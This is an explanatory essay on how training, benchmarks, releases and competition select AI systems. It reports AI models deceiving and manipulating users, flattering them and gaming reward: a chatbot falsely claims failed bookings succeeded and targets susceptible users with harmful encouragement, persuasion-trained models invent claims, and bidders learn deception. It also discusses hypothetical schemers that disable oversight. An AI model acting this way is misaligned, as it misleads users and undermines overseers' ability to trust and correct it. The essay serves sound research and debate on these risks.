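Deezer now excludes tracks it identifies as AI-generated from its recommendations, and does not pay for plays it considers fraudulent. This gives an advantage to tracks its software fails to recognise, much as hand weeding favoured barnyard grass that looked like rice. Those tracks would also be missing from Deezer's count. The figures show that uploaders respond to the payment rule, but not whether they calculate the returns themselves or copy others who have made money.

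### What a platform can alter

A platform can rank posts by a signal other than engagement. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged and ranked them by whether the participant wanted to see more like them. The resulting feeds contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement-ranked ones, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the participants' opponents stayed about the same. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and participants' exposure to their own side did not increase.

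The classifier that Piccardi and colleagues used is another possible signal, but it is uncertain how much engagement, if any, a platform would lose by using it. In the preprint, people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower reshared 0.46 per cent of posts, against 0.74 per cent in the control group, and liked 4.15 per cent, against 4.96 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a company that depends on engagement would want a larger trial before ruling out a loss of that size.

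Changing a signal's weight is simpler. Facebook reduced the value of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 announced internally that it would cut the value to zero. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, reducing the weight limited the spread of misinformation and toxic posts. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) instead tested promoting verified news to 13,835 simulated users. Moving news to prominent positions increased engagement with it more than adding extra news or attaching celebrity endorsements. Only the effect of adding news was compared with results from a study of real people, which found an effect in the same direction.

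How a music service divides subscription fees also affects whether fraud is profitable. When all fees are pooled and paid out by share of total plays, an account playing 636 songs a day at half a cent each generates about $95 a month, far more than a typical subscription costs. A service could instead divide each subscriber's fee among the tracks that subscriber plays, as SoundCloud began doing for some artists in 2021. A fraudster's account could then never return more than the fraudster paid for it, although hijacking other people's accounts could still be profitable.

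Facebook's feed software gave a post credit for the comments and shares it was likely to attract along its whole chain of reshares, so a post could rise because of arguments among people its author had never met. Early tests showed that reducing this credit for civic and health posts helped curb false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, would not launch the change if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions".

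## What selects AI systems today

On social media, people's reactions affect which posts spread. Reactions to a chatbot's answers can also change the chatbot itself, because its developer may use those reactions in training. Training is one of six filters that affect which AI systems people use and which traits later systems inherit.

| Filter | Who selects | Signal | What carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|
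| Training updates | An automatic procedure that engineers set up | Prediction errors, reward scores | Adjusted parameters |
| Choice among candidates | The developer's staff | Internal tests, trial users' reactions | The chosen version and the training changes behind it |
| Benchmarks | Developers and customers who compare scores | Test results, public votes | Models and methods that score well |
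| Release | The developer's managers | Safety checks, trials, testers' impressions | A version that the public can use |
| User choice | People and businesses | Usefulness, price, habit, attachment | Continued service, and income and feedback for the next version |
| Reuse | Developers inside or outside the company | Quality, licence, reputation | Parameters, or answers that serve as training data |

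The filters overlap. If a company uses the same test to guide training, pick a version and advertise that version, a flaw in the test affects all three.

### Training updates

A language model first learns to predict text through gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, would affect its errors. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats this many times. The process is closer to one shop owner adjusting one shop's hours than to selection in a population, because there is only one set of parameters, with no rival sets to eliminate or copy. The adjustments are also directed, unlike mutations.

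Later training often uses *reinforcement learning*. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The possible responses behave somewhat like competing variants. Suppose a model flatters people about their business plans 20 per cent of the time and is frank otherwise. If flattery scores slightly better, so that each update multiplies its odds by 1.1, the model will flatter 63 per cent of the time after 20 updates and 92 per cent after 40. The share of flattering answers grows by the same rule as the share of a faster-growing type in a population.

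A real network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so rewarding it for flattery about business plans may also make it more flattering about poems. This resembles a correlated response, except that it comes from shared parameters rather than from traits that vary together across a population.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that training will not reliably produce the goals developers want. According to a summary of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) in *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, evolution selected humans purely for reproductive fitness, yet humans don't mind using condoms. Quintin Pope had objected to such arguments in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argued that evolution shaped brains that then learned for themselves, making over a billion updates in 20 years by his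 estimate, and that most of this learning was lost when people died. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts an AI's behaviour directly. According to a summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, developers can also penalise behaviour they dislike, whereas evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that explaining one development in human history does not make evolution irrelevant as evidence. The differences Pope identifies weaken the analogy, but developers can penalise only behaviour they notice. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, argues without the analogy that the training data may fit "be helpful" and "get people to press thumbs-up" equally well.

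### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, other language models played users who talked with the chatbot and rated its answers, and the researchers then retrained it on those ratings.

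Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy scenario, it learned to encourage violence or drug use when users wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose, as a simplification, that susceptible users approve only of harmful encouragement and everyone else only of sound advice. A chatbot that always gives sound advice gets 98 per cent approval, one that always encourages harm gets 2 per cent, and one that tells the users apart gets 100 per cent.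 Targeting therefore earns the most reward, but its two-point gain over always giving sound advice is easy to mistake for a small improvement in quality.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the lies but selected for manipulation the filter could not detect, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with people, often missed the change and did not detect it at all when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

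The experiment involved no real users. Its descriptions of susceptible users portrayed them as gullible, although Williams and colleagues got similar results without that cue. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how common this is in commercial chatbots.

### Choosing the version with the best score

Developers often finish training with several versions of a model that do well at different things, and can use a public leaderboard to help choose between them. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 per cent of the time when the two are compared.

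*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

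A developer who picks the top-scoring version can benefit from luck as well as from real differences. Suppose that 27 versions have true scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the limited number of votes adds random errors of the same size. The highest score will be about 28 points above the versions' true average. About half of that lead comes from real quality and half from luck. New votes will gradually remove the part due to luck, but the developer will still have a better-than-average version.

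The size of the gain is in dispute. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, and in another, about 100 points from testing 10. Arena's *Our response* objects that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. In Arena's simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough for a model to win 51.6 per cent of the time against an equally good one. But that simulation used identical versions, so it measured only the gain from luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's position, argues that helping a developer find a truly better version is part of a benchmark's job.

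Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is fair, but a company that can publish only the higher score still gains a few places. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

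Arena says that any developer may test several versions, and that it planned to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. New votes can correct a lucky score, but a version can also be better at winning votes without being better at other work. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first reply missed the main problem, which was that unpublished scores reward companies for gaming the system.

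### How a sycophantic GPT-4o passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for a tenth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.54. If they count for more than a third, the flattering answer does. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings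 contributed.

The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable figures and released the update because trial users had responded well. But the trial measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which training had just begun to reward, so it was poorly suited to catching sycophancy.

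After the release, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account on 2 May, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even if trial users liked the model. Those changes would give the expert testers' doubts more influence than they had in April.

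### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users grew attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, so many paying customers objected that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said these customers wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied nearly 1,500 posts about the removal and found that more than a fifth called the model a companion, as National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports.

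The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Campaigners replied that this figure understated demand, because ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 by default and free users could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI may also have considered seven lawsuits filed in November 2025, which alleged that the model had manipulated users' emotions.

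*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the campaign to save GPT-4o after its retirement. More than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, and by 11 October a petition had 23,930 signatures. Campaigners first asked for the model back, then asked OpenAI to publish its parameters, and later said that a promise not to delete them would be a start. OpenAI had not answered the campaigners by October. It still sold some versions of GPT-4o to software developers, but planned to withdraw the oldest on 23 October.

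If the parameters had been public, users could have kept GPT-4o running themselves. With a closed model, users' preferences count only if the owner acts on them, which is one reason to compare such models to domesticated animals.

### Passing traits to later models

A model can influence its successors even after it has been retired. Developers who fine-tune or merge open-weight models copy their parameters, which is how the family trees on Hugging Face grow. OpenAI trains its models partly on responses that people or existing models have written, so a new model could also pick up an older one's habits without inheriting any of its parameters. If staff keep the answers that users liked best, users' approval affects both the old model and the new one's training data. Inheritance through answers is harder to trace than shared parameters, because outsiders rarely know which answers a developer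 used.

### Why selection does not settle a model's motives

The filters judge a model mainly by its behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built their *behavioral selection model* (2025) around this problem. It asks which patterns of reasoning would act during training in ways that preserve their own influence after release. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds:

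- *Fitness-seekers* aim at being selected, or at something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* have another long-term goal and seek selection because it will give them the power to pursue that goal.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happen to score well in training, such as pleasing the user or making a program pass its tests by any means.

If fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges all do whatever scores best, their training scores cannot be used to distinguish them. Suppose that before testing, a system has a 20 per cent chance of being a fitness-seeker, a 10 per cent chance of being a schemer and a 70 per cent chance of being a kludge. If each type would certainly pass every test, a pass leaves those chances unchanged. But after release, a schemer might disable oversight, while a kludge might only cope badly with unfamiliar situations.

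Other influences, which Mallen calls "implicit priors", therefore determine which motives emerge. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal over a kludge, because a goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced everywhere. A schemer also has to work out that being selected serves its real goal, and it may lose the ability to do so if training never requires that step. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) instead propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters from text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, the motives that emerge depend heavily on which characters are available when that later training starts.

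Different filters may also favour different motives. Anders argues in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* that reinforcement learning favours models that seek reward in the task at hand, and considers these the most likely kind. But developers who repeatedly choose among versions could favour models that behave well to protect a longer-term goal. Redwood Research's essay warns that training away the reward-seekers developers can detect may leave others that are harder to spot.

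An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI narrowed the possibilities somewhat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the *grader*, the system that scores its work, preferred one style of code while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often a style was used by the copy that believed the grader preferred it. If that copy used the style 80 per cent of the time and the other copy 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

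This gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved before any safety training. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, the researchers applied the method to a model Redwood had trained to cheat on its tasks and found a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. These results suggest that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but the measure does not distinguish wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else.

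Motives may also change after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original account left out the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might matter more than anything else. It also predicts that AI systems' motives will change during use, through something like cultural evolution, once the systems can remember more and communicate better with one another.

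## Experiments with competing AI agents

Researchers can watch selection among AI systems on a small scale by putting agents in a simulated market, removing those that fail and copying those that succeed. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with agents that sell answers to arithmetic problems.

### A market for arithmetic

Each market had twenty agents, all running on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round all twenty got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. There were two payment rules:

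- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 and tokens were free.
- In the token market, each token the agent wrote cost 1 and wrong answers were free.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent started with that prompt and 1,000 units. Every population began with rewritten versions of one plain prompt, which said only that the agent worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit its answer with a tool. Each run lasted 25 rounds, and each condition had ten runs.

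Under these rules, an agent in the accuracy market breaks even if 80 per cent of its answers are right. The first agents got 37 per cent right, and at that rate an agent loses 215 a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The first agents used about 309, which also leads to bankruptcy in the fifth round.

The two markets soon diverged. These are averages over ten runs, and the last column comes from a control with no payments.

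| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The prompts are in plain English, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". In the token market they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

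Accuracy collapsed when agents stopped writing out their work, because a language model does much of its arithmetic by writing intermediate steps. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent that wrote no steps had to produce a long answer in one go. Across all 1,751 agents, the amount written had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy. The token market rewarded right and wrong answers equally, so the fall in accuracy was a correlated response to selection for writing less.

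Selection was harsher in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. About two agents went bankrupt per round, compared with 0.74 in the accuracy market. Even in the last round, the average agent used 160 tokens and lost 60 units.

### Mutation bias and the neutral control

The rewriting step could also have changed the agents. If a language model tends to add advice about working carefully whenever it rewrites a prompt, accuracy will rise even if survival is random. This is *mutation bias*, a tendency for copying changes to go in one direction. In the Price equation it belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) uses the idea of "cultural attractors" to describe a related effect, in which texts change as language models pass them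 along a chain.

The control kept the rewriting but removed the market. Each round, the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant at the 0.05 level after correction for the study's twelve tests (p = 0.117), though it would have been without the correction (p = 0.039). Token use also rose, but not significantly. The rewriting itself may therefore have favoured longer, more careful answers. Ten runs are too few to settle this. The 15,000 answers in the whole experiment add little, because agents in the same run share ancestors and each run counts as one observation.

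Comparison with the control suggests that selection had a smaller effect in the accuracy market, and a larger one in the token market, than the changes from the starting levels indicate. In the accuracy market, accuracy ended 57 points above where it started but only 27 points above the control. In the token market, selection lowered accuracy even though rewriting may have been raising it, and accuracy ended 57 points below the control. These comparisons are rough because the control replaced more than twice as many agents as the accuracy market did, which gave any bias more chances to build up.

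Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes to selection. They exclude the fourth, token use, because it was not significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the control.

### Why no agent could have been scheming

These agents lacked the information they would have needed to scheme to be selected. Pilgrim and colleagues never told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt. The agents got no feedback on their answers and kept no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either.

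The token market's agents kept their costs down and gave useless answers. This resembles the selfish behaviour that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has predicted, but the agents were following instructions to keep quiet, not pursuing interests of their own. Examining one of them for bad motives would not have revealed the fault, which was in the payment rule.

### What a more realistic market might do

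The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some settings in a pilot. The agents did not trade or communicate. Few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten, so the token market is a better guide to work that customers can't or don't check.

Most real customers put a price in some form on both accuracy and tokens, but neither market did. The final averages give a rough idea of what might happen if one did. The careful agents in the accuracy market used 283 more tokens per answer than the silent agents in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. If tokens cost 1 each, the careful agents do better when the fine for a wrong answer is above 283/0.84, or about 337. With a fine of 500 they would do better by 137 a round, and with a fine of 200 the silent agents would do better by 115.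 A prompt that asks for brief working might beat both, but it would take another experiment to find out.

### Cooperation that depends on the model

Selection is harder to isolate when agents know what they are competing for. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game of giving. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, the agents formed pairs, and one member of each pair could give any amount to the other, who received double that amount. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round and could refuse to help one that had given little. If every donor gave everything, the agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units, compared with 10 if nobody gave anything.

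In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, the six richest agents in each generation survived to the next. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote modified versions. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs with each of three models. Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose and then collapsed in several runs. In sample strategies from the first and last generations, the opening donation rose from 40 to 62 per cent for Claude and fell from 20 to 6 per cent for GPT-4o.

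In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away between 50 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs some minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish that.

These results show signs of selection. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors had been more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. That could be mutation bias, which Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out. Keeping a random half of the agents in some runs would have provided a neutral control. The newcomers also knew the rules and the condition for survival, so they could work out improvements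 for themselves.

The ranking of companies' models has not held up in newer tests. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four recent models, though the models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma rather than the giving game.

### Larger groups and selfish instructions

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) largely avoided mutation bias by having the models write all their strategies in advance. Three models wrote strategies under instructions to be either "collective" or "selfish". The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one instruction, who played games in groups and could copy the model and instruction of another user picked at random. The chance of copying was 50 per cent if both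 users had earned the same, and 73 per cent if the other had earned more by the largest possible margin. Users also occasionally switched instructions at random. On their own, these switches would push the population towards an even split, so they cannot explain a lasting majority for either instruction.

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish instructions, depending on the game. Total earnings were 4 to 23 per cent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, 56 per cent of users ended up with the collective instruction in a game about a shared resource, and earnings were 91 per cent of the way to the best result. In a game about paying for a public good, 40 per cent of users ended up with it and earnings were 65 per cent of the way. In a game about preventing a disaster, 18 per cent did and earnings were 57 per cent of the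 way.

Willis and colleagues suggest that selection between groups helped cooperators when groups were small. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, about one in sixteen random groups of four will consist entirely of such users, while a group of 64 almost never will. But group size also changed the incentives, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from selection between groups. The public-good game doubles the group's contributions and divides them equally among its members, so a member who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.50 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64.

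### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience by training two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the audience's choices. For each of 1,024 products, election candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model to write more messages like the winning ones.

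The table gives results for models that were also trained to predict the audience's comments. A win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement over the untrained model. GPT-4o judged which messages were harmful.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
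| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models, so harm increased on nine of the ten measures. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The often-quoted election figures in the paper's abstract combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in harm, so together they do not describe either model.

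Harm did not always increase with success. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40 per cent, from about nine cases to thirteen in 1,024 sales pitches, although its pitches hardly won more often. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of personal biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again on average, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The gain in persuasiveness is better supported than the increase in harm, at least for sales, because real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

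Like other training, this is learning rather than selection, because the competitors were two drafts by the same model. Selection would require, for example, that firms with deceptive sales agents grow at the expense of firms with honest ones. El and Zou also compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models fine-tuned on randomly picked drafts. Models trained on random drafts would serve as a neutral control, showing how much of the harm came from the audience's preferences.

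In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect using reinforcement learning. They trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with a reward based almost entirely on how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also became worse at recognising invented claims as false, so part of the increase may be error rather than deliberate lying. Guiding the models towards acceptable tactics and penalising other tactics gave the best compromise between persuasion and honesty.

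### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also learn without changes to their parameters. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a client's contract. Each knows its own abilities and costs, but the client sees only what the bidders say. Afterwards, an agent reviews the conversation and the result, considers why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. Agents that did this won more contracts, and more of their statements were deceptive. Agents advised to compete honestly could also win often, but their strategies worked less well on new contracts.

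The agents had already lied in most sessions before they revised their instructions, and deception then became more frequent and more effective. The simulation also favoured deception, because clients never discovered a lie and could not take their business elsewhere next time. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means that a rare alternative cannot spread in a population using the strategy. Testing this would require a population of bidders that replace one another, but in this experiment each agent revised its own instructions once.

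### Telling selection from learning

| Experiment | What varies | What is inherited | Who or what selects | What emerged | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | A rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt | Bankruptcy and profit | Careful or silent agents, depending on the payment rule | Selection |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies for giving | Survivors' strategies, passed on as advice | Final wealth | More or less giving, depending on the model | Selection mixed with redesign |
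| Willis and colleagues | Choice of model and instruction | An exact copy of both | Users, who tend to copy higher earners | Selfish majorities in large groups | Selection |
| El and Zou | Drafts by one model | Adjusted parameters | A simulated audience | More persuasive messages, usually with more harm | Learning |
| Ying and colleagues | One agent's instructions over time | The agent's own revised instructions | The client picks a winner, and the agent decides what to change | More wins and more deception | Learning |

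If no agent could change after it entered the experiment, El and Zou's model and Ying's bidders would stay as they were. Vallinder and Hughes's population could still change as poorer agents left, but some of the change would come from newcomers redesigning the strategies they read. In Pilgrim's experiment, fines worked by bankrupting careless agents, which were replaced by rewritten copies of more successful ones. The fines could not teach agents to be careful, because the agents never changed after entering.

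## Will selection make AI systems selfish?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems far more capable than the token market's silent calculators could also prosper at people's expense. He predicts that competition will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power, even if many developers try to prevent it. Philosophers and biologists have since disputed this prediction, and much of their disagreement is about who decides which AI systems multiply.

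### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for selection.
2. Competition between companies and between states makes this selection strong and weakens the safety measures that might counteract it.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish traits, and the circumstances in which it favours altruism will not hold between advanced AI systems and people.
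4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

In support of the first premise, Hendrycks expects many different AI systems because armies, companies and private users want different things. Later systems resemble earlier ones even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked.

He supports the second with a story about two companies. One tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will generally do better. Suppose both agents earn 100 a month lawfully, and each has one chance a month to gain another 10 by breaking the law. If the risk of detection is 5 per cent and the fine is 100, the average fine is 5, so the rival's agent breaks the law and earns 105 on average. If the fine rises to 400,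 the average fine is 20, so the rival's agent obeys the law and both earn 100.

Fines can thus remove the looser agent's advantage, but they never make it earn less than the other agent as long as it calculates correctly. Buyers and insurers can make it earn less if they know how each agent will behave. For example, an insurer that charges an extra 6 a month to cover the looser agent reduces that agent's earnings from 105 to 99. Hendrycks's account applies best where customers see only results.

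Oversight also costs money, so a company can save by no longer checking an agent that has run good advertising campaigns for a year. Once AI systems design their own successors, people lose influence over the next generation too, and generations could become very short. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage takes about 920 generations to grow from 1 to 99 per cent of a population. That is 230 years at four generations a year, but less than six weeks at one an hour.

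Hendrycks calls behaviour *selfish* if it increases the spread of a system's own information, often at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals. The mothers are then ready to mate sooner, so genes for this behaviour spread, although no lion is trying to spread them.

This definition of selfishness is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also includes AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human control. By that standard, combine harvesters were selfish towards the farm labourers they replaced, and it would not be surprising if influential AI systems were selfish too. The more alarming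 conclusion, that AI agents will deceive, seek power and protect themselves, needs stronger support.

Altruism does evolve in nature, mainly among relatives or where animals can expect favours in return. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity will protect people from selfish AI. Even selfish humans depend on other humans to get things done, but advanced AI systems might eventually need nothing from us. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) calls some misalignment "inevitable given natural selection", but also writes only that natural selection "may be" a dominant force in AI development.

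His remedies are to design agents' motivations carefully, to constrain what they can do, and to build institutions that encourage cooperation. He thinks one careful developer is not enough, because less careful ones would outcompete it. He also allows that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that drives selection, so by his own account the second premise could turn out false.

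### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs also meet them, but by killing aggressive animals or not letting them mate, breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient, which is close to the opposite of selfish.

Biologists usually call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and *feral* if it has escaped that control. A population can also be partly domesticated, like house cats, most of which choose their own mates. AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated by this test, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

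Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of shifting the meaning of "natural selection". His first premise uses the term in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, but his evidence for the third premise comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which nobody bred. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is reasonable for deciding whether selection occurs, but not for deciding whether the survivors will be selfish. To connect the first premise to the third, the argument needs a further claim about who or what selects AI systems.

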